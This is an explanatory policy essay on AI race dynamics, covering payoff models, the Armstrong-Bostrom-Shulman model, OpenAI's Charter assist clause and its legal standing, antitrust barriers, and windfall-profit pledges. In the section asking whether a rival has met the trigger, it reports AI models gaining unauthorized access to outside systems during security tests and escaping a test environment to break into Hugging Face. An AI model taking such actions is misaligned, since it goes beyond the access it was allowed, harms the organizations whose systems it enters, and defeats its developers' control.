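# Measures against the AI race itself: assist pledges, antitrust exemptions, shared safety floors and international agreements

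## How a race erodes caution, and what it means to act on the race itself

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by moving faster, and spends less on safety than all of them would prefer if they could agree. The racers are mainly frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), and the governments of the countries they work in. Most AI safety work targets a particular danger, such as someone using a model to build a weapon or a model slipping out of its developer's control. Other measures target the competition itself. A company can promise to stop competing with a rival that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help it instead. A legislature can let competitors agree on safety without breaking antitrust law, and two governments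 can accept a limit that binds both. AGI here means, as in OpenAI's Charter, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The case for such measures depends on the claim that companies may all rush even when they would all prefer to be cautious. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

### Two laboratories and one prize

Two laboratories, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. If a disaster happens, each lab loses 100 and neither collects the prize. Each lab can be careful or hasty. A hasty lab might test for less time or assign fewer people to safety research.

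If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time and the risk rises to 15%. If both are hasty, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 25%.

A lab's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning without a disaster, minus 100 times the chance of a disaster. If two labs are both careful, each gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5. If only one hurries, it gets 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 53, and the careful lab gets 2. If both hurry, each gets 12.5.

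| Payoff to A, payoff to B | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 42.5, 42.5 | 2, 53 |
| A is hasty | 53, 2 | 12.5, 12.5 |

If B is careful, A gets 53 from haste and 42.5 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 12.5 from haste and 2 from care. Haste is worth 10.5 more either way, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both labs choose haste, and each gets 12.5 with a 25% risk of disaster. If both had been careful, each would have got 42.5 with a 5% risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The labs end up in it even though neither is reckless and both know all the payoffs.

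*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to separate the contest for the prize from the hazard that labs share. In its two-laboratory example, when both labs are careful and one switches to haste, that lab gains 10.5 and its rival loses 40.5. Part of the rival's loss is prize money that goes to the hasty lab, and the rest is the rival's share of the danger that haste creates. The incentive to hurry in this example comes entirely from the contest. If haste no longer improved the odds of winning, a lab that hurried alone would get 27.5 instead of 42.5, which is less than the 32 it gets when both are careful, so neither would hurry.

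Gan models three labs going through a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. Removing competition before the other force in the model closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between those two paths if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%. When Gan averages over both orders of removing the two forces, competition's share falls to 65% and 44%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the finding that competition matters a good deal is more robust.

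*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes companies cutting safety until winning is barely worth anything, even to the winner. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, a worse outcome than the 12.5 in the table.

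But the dilemma depends on the numbers. If the loss from a disaster rises from 100 to anything above 205 and nothing else changes, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could push states towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Competition can also make firms too slow. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but some firms wait so that rivals run the risky experiments for them. Labs also act on the loss they expect, so two labs that both think a disaster very unlikely will race even if the true loss is well above 205.

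### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which any number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

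A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the two-laboratory example enmity is 0.5, because losing the prize is halfway between winning it and suffering the disaster. The model is solved by finding the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice.

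When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with µ, because capability then largely determines who wins and cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances.

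The authors repeat the exercise for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
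| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and so, mostly, does adding teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Extra teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Later models mostly agree that adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and in Gan's model each lab races harder as more labs join.

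Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.2 and accept an 80% chance of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, the runner-up could gain by taking more risk to overtake it. Teams that can't see how close the race is don't have this reason to cut safety so far. The paper calls this "the curse of too much information". But public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and µ at 0.5, the risk is 67% when everything is public, 78% when each team knows only its own strength, and 50% when no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

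This would be a problem for any measure that asks developers to share information with each other, so it matters how much the result depends on the model's simplifications, two of which look important.

One assumption is that the rival with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this, so that a lead only improves the odds. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are level. In the model, the first effect usually prevails, and the race is safer when rivals' positions are public than when they are private, unless a small lead nearly decides the race.

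The other is that every team moves once and can never respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the hazard is low and pace themselves when it is high, holding capabilities back so that safety research can keep up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm whose internal progress comes to light only after a delay can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

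Frontier developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, which seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting than to a single move made without seeing what rivals do. The 2013 warning still applies to a final sprint, where a narrow lead might decide the outcome and nobody expects another round.

Based on their model, Armstrong and colleagues also suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. They noted that two of their suggestions conflict, since the secrecy that lowers risk in the model makes trust harder to build.

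### The one-developer test

A measure against the race works by changing what rivals gain from moving fast, what they know about each other, or what they can credibly promise. One way to identify such measures is to check whether they would become pointless if only one developer existed.

A lone AI developer would still need a bioweapons filter, which stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen, because its model could help a terrorist just as well. The filter reduces that danger but does not affect the race. An antitrust exemption for safety work acts only on the race, because it protects cooperation between competitors from antitrust liability, and a lone developer has no competitors.

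A shared testing standard acts only partly on the race itself. The tests may reveal a dangerous ability before release, so they would be worth running even if there were only one developer. Sharing the standard matters only when there are rivals, because it assures each developer that the others can't get ahead by testing less. These two parts could succeed or fail separately, so evaluating the standard means asking both whether the tests find dangers and whether the common obligation stops developers from gaining by skipping them.

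The test identifies measures that act on the competition, but it doesn't show which of them calm it. Export controls on advanced chips would have no point in a world with one developer, so they pass the test, yet a government may impose them in order to win the race.

Even a successful measure against the race leaves some risk. In the two-laboratory example, it can reduce the risk from 25% to 5% at most. The remaining 5% comes from the technology and the people handling it, and only measures such as filters, testing and better alignment research can reduce it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates this with the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in January 1986, when the space race had largely cooled, and the Chernobyl reactor, a state project under no competitive pressure.

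### The race as a risk of its own

The same overview lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, next to malicious use, organizational accidents and rogue AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the structural one, in which competition pushes companies and militaries into unsafe deployments that are in nobody's interest. They attach six remedies to it:

- safety regulation that holds all developers to a common standard
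- documentation of training data
- human oversight of important AI decisions, above all the decision to launch nuclear weapons
- AI for defence against cyberattacks
- international coordination, ideally with verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others are keeping an agreement
- public control of general-purpose AI, for instance through a joint project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory

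By the one-developer test, only some of the measures on this list address the race itself. Documentation, oversight and cyberdefence would all be useful with a single developer. Regulation is mixed in the same way as the shared testing standard. International coordination directly addresses the race, and a joint project would go further by deliberately creating a world with one developer.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four core risks (loss of control, misuse, war, and authoritarian lock-in) and treats racing as a drawback of particular paths, such as light regulation or a US national project, rather than as a separate risk. This approach has some merit, because a race kills people only if it produces an unsafe system or a war, and its contribution to the deaths is hard to separate from theirs.

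Experts asked to score the AI race rated it a high risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons in between. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of 24 risks, "competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

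With "pragmatic mitigations" the figure fell to about 7%, while dangerous capabilities fell only from 21.5% to 12% and weapons from 21.0% to 12%. The researchers left "pragmatic mitigations" almost undefined, so each expert may have had a different package in mind. The researchers also warn that their study design can't show why some risks fell further than others. The figures therefore don't establish that experts in general find the race the easiest of the big risks to reduce, though some clearly do. One wrote that developers could form a mutual insurance company, police each other through it and set minimum standards, and that this would take only "a little bit of coordination". The same expert was less sure about the international level.

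The absolute figures need even more caution. Between 34 and 163 participants rated each risk, and they rated only risks in their own field, which specialists may well overrate. When all the experts named their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not rank in the top five.

### Where a measure can act

The payoff table offers four places to intervene, and the numbers give a feel for how much each would have to change.

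**The prize.** In the example, labs benefit from haste because winning is worth so much more than losing. If the prize were worth less than about 49 instead of 100, both labs would choose care. Sharing the winnings has a similar effect because it narrows the gap between winner and loser. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that sharing the winnings amounts to lowering enmity in the Armstrong model.

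A rule can penalize haste or remove it as an option. Any penalty above 10.5 for the hasty lab makes caution the better choice, provided the penalty is certain. Askell and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures. A safety floor, a minimum standard that all competing developers must meet or promise to meet, works in the same way.

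**Information** about B's behavior makes no difference in the example as it stands, because haste is worth 10.5 more to A whether or not A can see what B is doing. If the labs face the same choice repeatedly, a lab that abandons caution gains 10.5 once but loses 30 in every later round in which its rival does the same in response. Restraint can then leave a lab better off, but only if its rival would notice haste. This is why otherwise very different proposals keep including verification and outside evaluators.

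**The power to commit.** A lab that keeps an unconditional promise to be careful gets a payoff of 2, while its hasty rival gets 53. Gan finds a milder version of this result: when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A promise to be careful if the other lab is works much better. If both labs can make that promise binding, the two lopsided outcomes disappear. The labs are left to choose between 42.5 each if both are careful and 12.5 each if both rush, so they no longer face a dilemma. To make such a deal, each lab has to believe the other, have some way of checking, and be legally free to agree.

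## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival

The best-known promise by an AI developer to leave the race comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter expressed concern about late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In its assist clause, OpenAI promises to drop out of the race and help a rival project if that project is both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and if it "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

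A lab that promises to be careful only if its rival is careful too has some protection, because it can go back to racing if the rival cheats. The assist clause gives OpenAI no such protection, because it requires the rival to be safe and close to AGI but not to do anything for OpenAI in return.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival makes more sense for an organization that doesn't mind who builds AGI first. In its Charter, OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign over OpenAI's corporate structure, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

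### What the wording leaves open

The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". A value-aligned project is presumably one that shares the Charter's aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not concentrating power. The Charter gives no role to an outside assessor, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. It could look at the rival's published policies, safety research and accident record, plus whatever the rival chose to show in private. But OpenAI would have an obvious reason to reject its closest competitor, because approving it would mean having to stop competing and assist it.

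The rival also needs only to be safety-conscious, so the clause would apply even if it were less careful than OpenAI. The clause would not apply if the lab closest to AGI were reckless. There is a case for this exclusion, since helping a reckless lab would be worse than racing it, but it leaves OpenAI free to keep racing in the situation where racing is most dangerous.

"Comes close to building AGI before we do" has at least two readings. It could mean that the rival gets close before OpenAI does, or that both are close and the rival looks likely to finish first. The difference matters a lot if the two labs are a few months apart, which is when a race puts the most pressure on safety. On the first reading, OpenAI would have no obligation in that case.

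The suggested trigger is more precise, but it requires a forecast, which OpenAI would again make itself. The best evidence would be the rival's unreleased models and its plans for training new ones, which a competitor normally can't see. "Success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. At the threshold, there is almost an even chance that the rival will not succeed within the two years. OpenAI would have stopped competing by then, and the Charter has no provision for starting again. The Charter also offers this trigger only as what a typical condition "might be", so OpenAI could choose another.

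The "case-by-case agreements" need the rival's consent. The rival could refuse help, or the two sides could disagree about whether it should include computing power, staff, money, or the trained models themselves. It's unclear whether OpenAI would still have to stop competing if the talks broke down.

For years, OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, included a different AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced that clause's wording over time on OpenAI's website. The clause appears to have ended on April 27, 2026. Microsoft had a great deal to lose from a loose definition of AGI, so it could be expected to argue over one. No rival has a contract with OpenAI under the assist clause, so no company is in a similar position to insist on what it means.

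### What quitting would change

The clause would remove one competitor and let the leading lab be more careful. In the earlier example from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader only 0.2 ahead of the runner-up accepts an 80% risk of disaster. If the runner-up quits and the next team is 0.7 behind the leader, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.7, which reduces the risk to 30%. The lead grows further if the runner-up also gives the leader staff and computers.

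But if the next team is only 0.25 behind, the risk cannot fall below 75%. One lab's promise to step aside therefore reduces risk most when only two labs are racing or the other labs are far behind. Assistance can also bring AGI sooner as well as make it safer, depending on how the leader uses it.

In the two-laboratory example, a lab that expects both sides to be hasty has an expected payoff of 12.5. If it quits and the remaining lab is careful, the risk of disaster drops to 5%. A quitter with no share of the prize then has an expected payoff of −5, because it gets nothing if things go well and still loses 100 if they go badly. With a share *x* of the prize, its expected payoff is 95*x* − 5, which exceeds 12.5 only if *x* is more than about 18%.

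| | The lab that quits | The lab that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody quits, both are hasty | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| One quits and gets no share | −5 | 90 |
| One quits and gets 20% of the prize | 14 | 71 |
| One quits and gets half the prize | 42.5 | 42.5 |

Both labs are better off than in a hasty race if the lab that quits gets between about 18% and 82% of the prize. The Charter promises that lab no share. This range depends on how bad the lab expects the race to be. If it expected both labs to be careful without a deal, it would want half the prize before it quit.

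Even with no financial share in a rival's success, a lab could find quitting worthwhile if it valued that success for its own sake. In the example, quitting is better for the lab than a hasty race if it values the rival's success at least about 30% as much as its own. A nonprofit that took the Charter's mission literally would easily meet that threshold. It is much less certain that a company with investors would, and OpenAI has since become one.

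### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and no draft assistance agreement has become public. It came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, just after its board fired CEO Sam Altman. Palazzolo, citing a person with direct knowledge, reports in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the board approached Dario Amodei, the co-founder and CEO of Anthropic, about merging the two companies. The approach was part of an attempt to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, but he quickly turned down the job.

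More emerged about two years later from a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, but the talks collapsed over what he called "practical obstacles". The Marketing AI Institute, a training and media company, thinks these probably involved both companies' investor agreements. Sutskever also testified that other directors were much more supportive and that one of them, Helen Toner, had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed this.

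The board does not appear to have been acting on the assist clause. It wanted a merger because it had just lost its CEO and wanted Amodei to fill the post, not because it had found that Anthropic was within two years of AGI. But the episode gives some idea of how hard the promise would be to carry out with no terms prepared. The investor problem would be worse now, because the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI alone is worth close to $200 billion and the company reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

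### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause isn't among them. In the passage of *Our principles* closest to it, Altman (2026) expects that there will be periods when OpenAI has to collaborate with governments, international agencies "and other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work".

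This is a fairly loose statement about pausing together. It sets no trigger for a pause, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing or to help anyone else finish first. One advantage over the Charter is that it could apply when several labs are equally advanced and none is an obvious candidate for assistance.

The two documents also point towards different outcomes. If the assist clause worked, it would concentrate talent and computing power in one trusted project. Altman writes that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and prefers a future in which many people hold power through widely available AI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, connects this with a post on Altman's personal blog earlier the same month. Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that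 the answer is for nobody to have the ring. That reasoning would also count against concentrating AGI in the hands of a safety-conscious rival.

Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the document doesn't mention the Charter or explain why it leaves out the assist clause. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work.

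Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may well be the company's view now, but the documents don't show it. OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the Charter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), by staff of the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact.

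### Legal standing after the restructuring

OpenAI may not be free to drop the Charter quietly. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, agreed not to object to the change, but each set conditions that mention the Charter.

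Delaware's condition is stronger than California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment by OpenAI that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the PBC to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The California text could be read narrowly as requiring only publication, although it would be odd to require a company to publish principles it was free to ignore.

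California's agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Its parties are OpenAI and the Attorney General, so a rival lab that thought it deserved help would have to persuade the state to act. The agreement cites the Charter by web address without reproducing the text. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of several changes, including any change to the corporation's mission, but an edit to the Charter's principles isn't on that list. So it's unclear whether OpenAI could delete the assist clause, leave the rest of the Charter online and still comply.

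OpenAI's earlier structure backed the clause more firmly. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the old for-profit company's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The new corporation's directors have a narrower duty. On safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' interests.

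Directors could therefore refuse to assist a rival on the ground that it would ruin the shareholders if they treated standing aside as a business decision, but not if they treated it as a safety issue. The Charter suggests that it is a safety issue, because the clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety" and its stated reason is a lack of time for precautions. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the scope of "safety and security".

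The nonprofit's board would probably make the final decision, since it appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. It must also approve any sale of material assets, which might cover a large transfer to a rival. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt model releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. But halting a release is only part of what the clause requires, and neither state's conditions mention a power to make the company assist a rival.

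Nine of the 11 members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the California agreement. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The other nine would have to decide, as directors of the charity, whether to end the main business of a company they also direct.

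### Has a rival already met the trigger?

Some critics argued in 2026 that the pledge's triggering condition had already been met and that OpenAI owed assistance to a rival. The argument holds only if AGI is near, a rival is ahead, and that rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

Altman's own forecast makes the first premise easy to defend. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which he said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If that's right, a competitor of roughly equal strength surely has a better-than-even chance within two years. OpenAI could answer that what Altman would call AGI may fall short of the Charter's definition. But because the clause is about the probability over two years, OpenAI would have to explain why a system Altman expects within months is still more than two years away from meeting that definition.

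The same forecast is a problem for the second premise because the forecast is about OpenAI's own system. A lab that expects to get there first can say that nobody has come close "before we do". If the clause also applied to the rival, the rival would be the one that should stop competing and assist OpenAI. Critics can fairly reply that this excuses any lab that believes it is slightly ahead, as labs tend to believe. That is a good criticism of how the clause is drafted, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has broken the promise.

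OpenAI could also deny that any rival is safe enough. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for assistance, but in July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's own record would make this argument awkward, though. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain calls this arguably the most serious known incident.

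If OpenAI stopped, the other developers would carry on, and judging by the models of the race, the leader would slow down only if the next competitor were well behind it. OpenAI could argue that it would lose everything by leaving and make little difference to the risk. This is probably its best argument on the merits, but the Charter contains no exception for a race with several competitors.

Altman's forecast seems to satisfy the two-year condition, but no one has shown that a rival is ahead in the sense the clause requires. OpenAI could settle some of this by saying how it reads the clause. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to do so in its first annual report on the mission, which the California agreement requires, and to describe what it has done to prepare to carry out the promise.

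### Why assistance could be an antitrust problem

Agreements between competitors face much more scrutiny under antitrust law than a company's decisions about its own business. OpenAI could decide alone to stop developing AGI, but assisting a rival would require an agreement with that rival. The Charter names no rival and binds no other company, so the antitrust difficulty would begin when OpenAI negotiated one of its case-by-case agreements.

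Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the assist clause alongside other accounts of the race to the bottom. He examines four antitrust concerns about cooperation between labs: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing competitively sensitive information. An assistance agreement could raise at least three, because OpenAI would be agreeing to produce less and leave a market to a competitor, and the two companies would have to exchange details of their unreleased models to establish that the trigger had been met.

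Felstead counts joint safety testing and shared computing for safety work among the useful forms of collaboration, and lending safety researchers to a rival seems similar. A promise to withdraw competing products would be much harder to defend.

In the two-laboratory example, quitting is worthwhile only if the quitter gets more than 18% of the prize, and that money would most naturally come from the lab that stays. This would make the legal problem worse, because one company would be paying its competitor to leave the market, which is close to the sort of deal that antitrust law exists to prevent. A regulator would look more favorably on an agreement with no payment, but OpenAI would have less reason to sign it.

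### Other developers

No other frontier developer appears to have made a comparable promise. Not For Private Gain describes the commitment as distinguishing OpenAI's mission from an ordinary AI company's. Felstead collects public statements of purpose from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which describe building reliable, trustworthy or beneficial AI but don't mention standing aside for a competitor. Anthropic has conditionally offered to slow down, but a lab that slows down alongside its rivals is still competing with them and could still win.

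## Promises to share the winnings

A lab that steps aside under OpenAI's assist clause gets no share of the winnings. A windfall clause lets every company keep competing, but each company that signs commits, before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines these as profits that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI.

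Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, except that it measures profits against gross world product, the output of the whole world economy:

| Part of the company's annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed roughly $100 billion. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

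O'Keefe and colleagues give four reasons for the clause: to address job losses, reduce inequality, support social stability and strengthen norms of developing AI for the common good. They don't list making the race safer. They also want signatories to always have a reason to earn more and to stay competitive with companies that haven't signed. Those aims are sensible for spreading wealth, but they limit how much the clause can reduce the pressure to race.

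### What sharing does to the two laboratories

Suppose the two labs in the earlier example agree that the winner will pay the loser a share *t* of the prize. A lab that hurries against a careful rival has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster and then an 80% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.85 × [0.8(1 − *t*) + 0.2*t*] × 100 − 15, or 53 − 51*t*. If both labs are careful, each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it, so each still gets 42.5. Care becomes the better choice once *t* exceeds about 21%.

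Against a hasty rival, a careful lab now gets 2 + 51*t* instead of 2, and a hasty one still gets 12.5. Being careful pays more if 51*t* exceeds 10.5, so the threshold is again about 21%. Above it, each lab does better by being careful whatever the other does, and both end up with 42.5 instead of 12.5.

Giving the money to the public has a weaker effect. A dollar paid to the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing by two dollars, while a dollar given to charity narrows it by only one. How much the labs care about the charity also matters:

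| Who receives the money | Share above which care is the better choice |
|---|---|
| The losing lab | 21% |
| The public, if both labs value any donation as much as their own profit | 34% |
| The public, if neither lab values the donations | 51% |

The schedule proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues would rarely reach these levels. A company would give away 21% of its total profit only if that profit exceeded about 11% of gross world product, and 34% only at about 20%. It would never give away 51%. The thresholds come from invented numbers, but they suggest that a clause written to spread wealth may be much too mild to change how a lab behaves. Paying rivals takes less money, though a deal between competitors to pool their profits is more likely to raise antitrust problems.

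### The clause in the Armstrong model

To study donations to good causes, Bova and colleagues add two quantities to the model by Armstrong and colleagues: the share of the prize that the winner has pledged, *τ*, and "donation enmity", *d*. Donation enmity is 0 if a company likes the donations as much as keeping the money, and 1 if it considers them no better than a disaster. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues also assume that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

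Under these assumptions, the clause multiplies the enmity between companies by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). Without a clause, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, with enmity at 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If all the companies pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, enmity falls to about 0.31 and the risk to 36%. But if donation enmity is 1, the multiplier is 1 and a pledge of any size leaves safety unchanged.

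In the two-laboratory example, by contrast, a large enough donation works even if the labs don't value it, because in a disaster each lab loses 100 on top of the prize, and the pledge doesn't reduce that loss. In the Armstrong model, companies have nothing at stake except what AI will bring them, so a pledge they don't value shrinks the gains from winning and the losses from disaster in the same proportion. Whether donations to the public slow a race therefore depends on what else the companies stand to lose.

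In this model, companies would often join voluntarily. In the paper's main case, with two companies, enmity at 0.5 and µ at 2, both gain by pledging the entire windfall if donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4, which means they value the donations at least 60% as much as keeping the money. With five companies, the same formula lowers that minimum to about 33%, because the race is then so dangerous that each company expects little from it and gives up little by signing.

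A leader may even want to sign after everyone's capabilities are known. A leader that would otherwise run a 60% risk does best by pledging about 71% of the prize, the smallest pledge that makes it fully safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71 because the runner-up no longer gains by taking risks to overtake it. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe has no reason to sign.

Bova and colleagues conclude that early pledges are credible because companies would rarely want to withdraw as they learn more. This is convincing only until someone wins. After that, the clause can no longer improve safety, and the winner only loses by keeping its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

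### OpenAI's profit cap

No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest any of them came was the "capped-profit" company that OpenAI (2019) created to raise billions of dollars for computing power. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps in later rounds. Any return above the caps belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit.

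The first cap was very high. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment had to return $1 billion before the cap applied. Later caps were lower, at least for a while. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects public information about the terms, quotes Altman describing the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". It also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

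OpenAI presented the cap mainly as a way to raise capital without giving up its mission. Its announcement linked investors' returns to the race only once, saying that OpenAI would merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a competitive race, even if this reduced or eliminated payouts to investors. Board members with a financial stake couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These terms were meant to make it easier for OpenAI to leave a race, and the cap played a smaller part.

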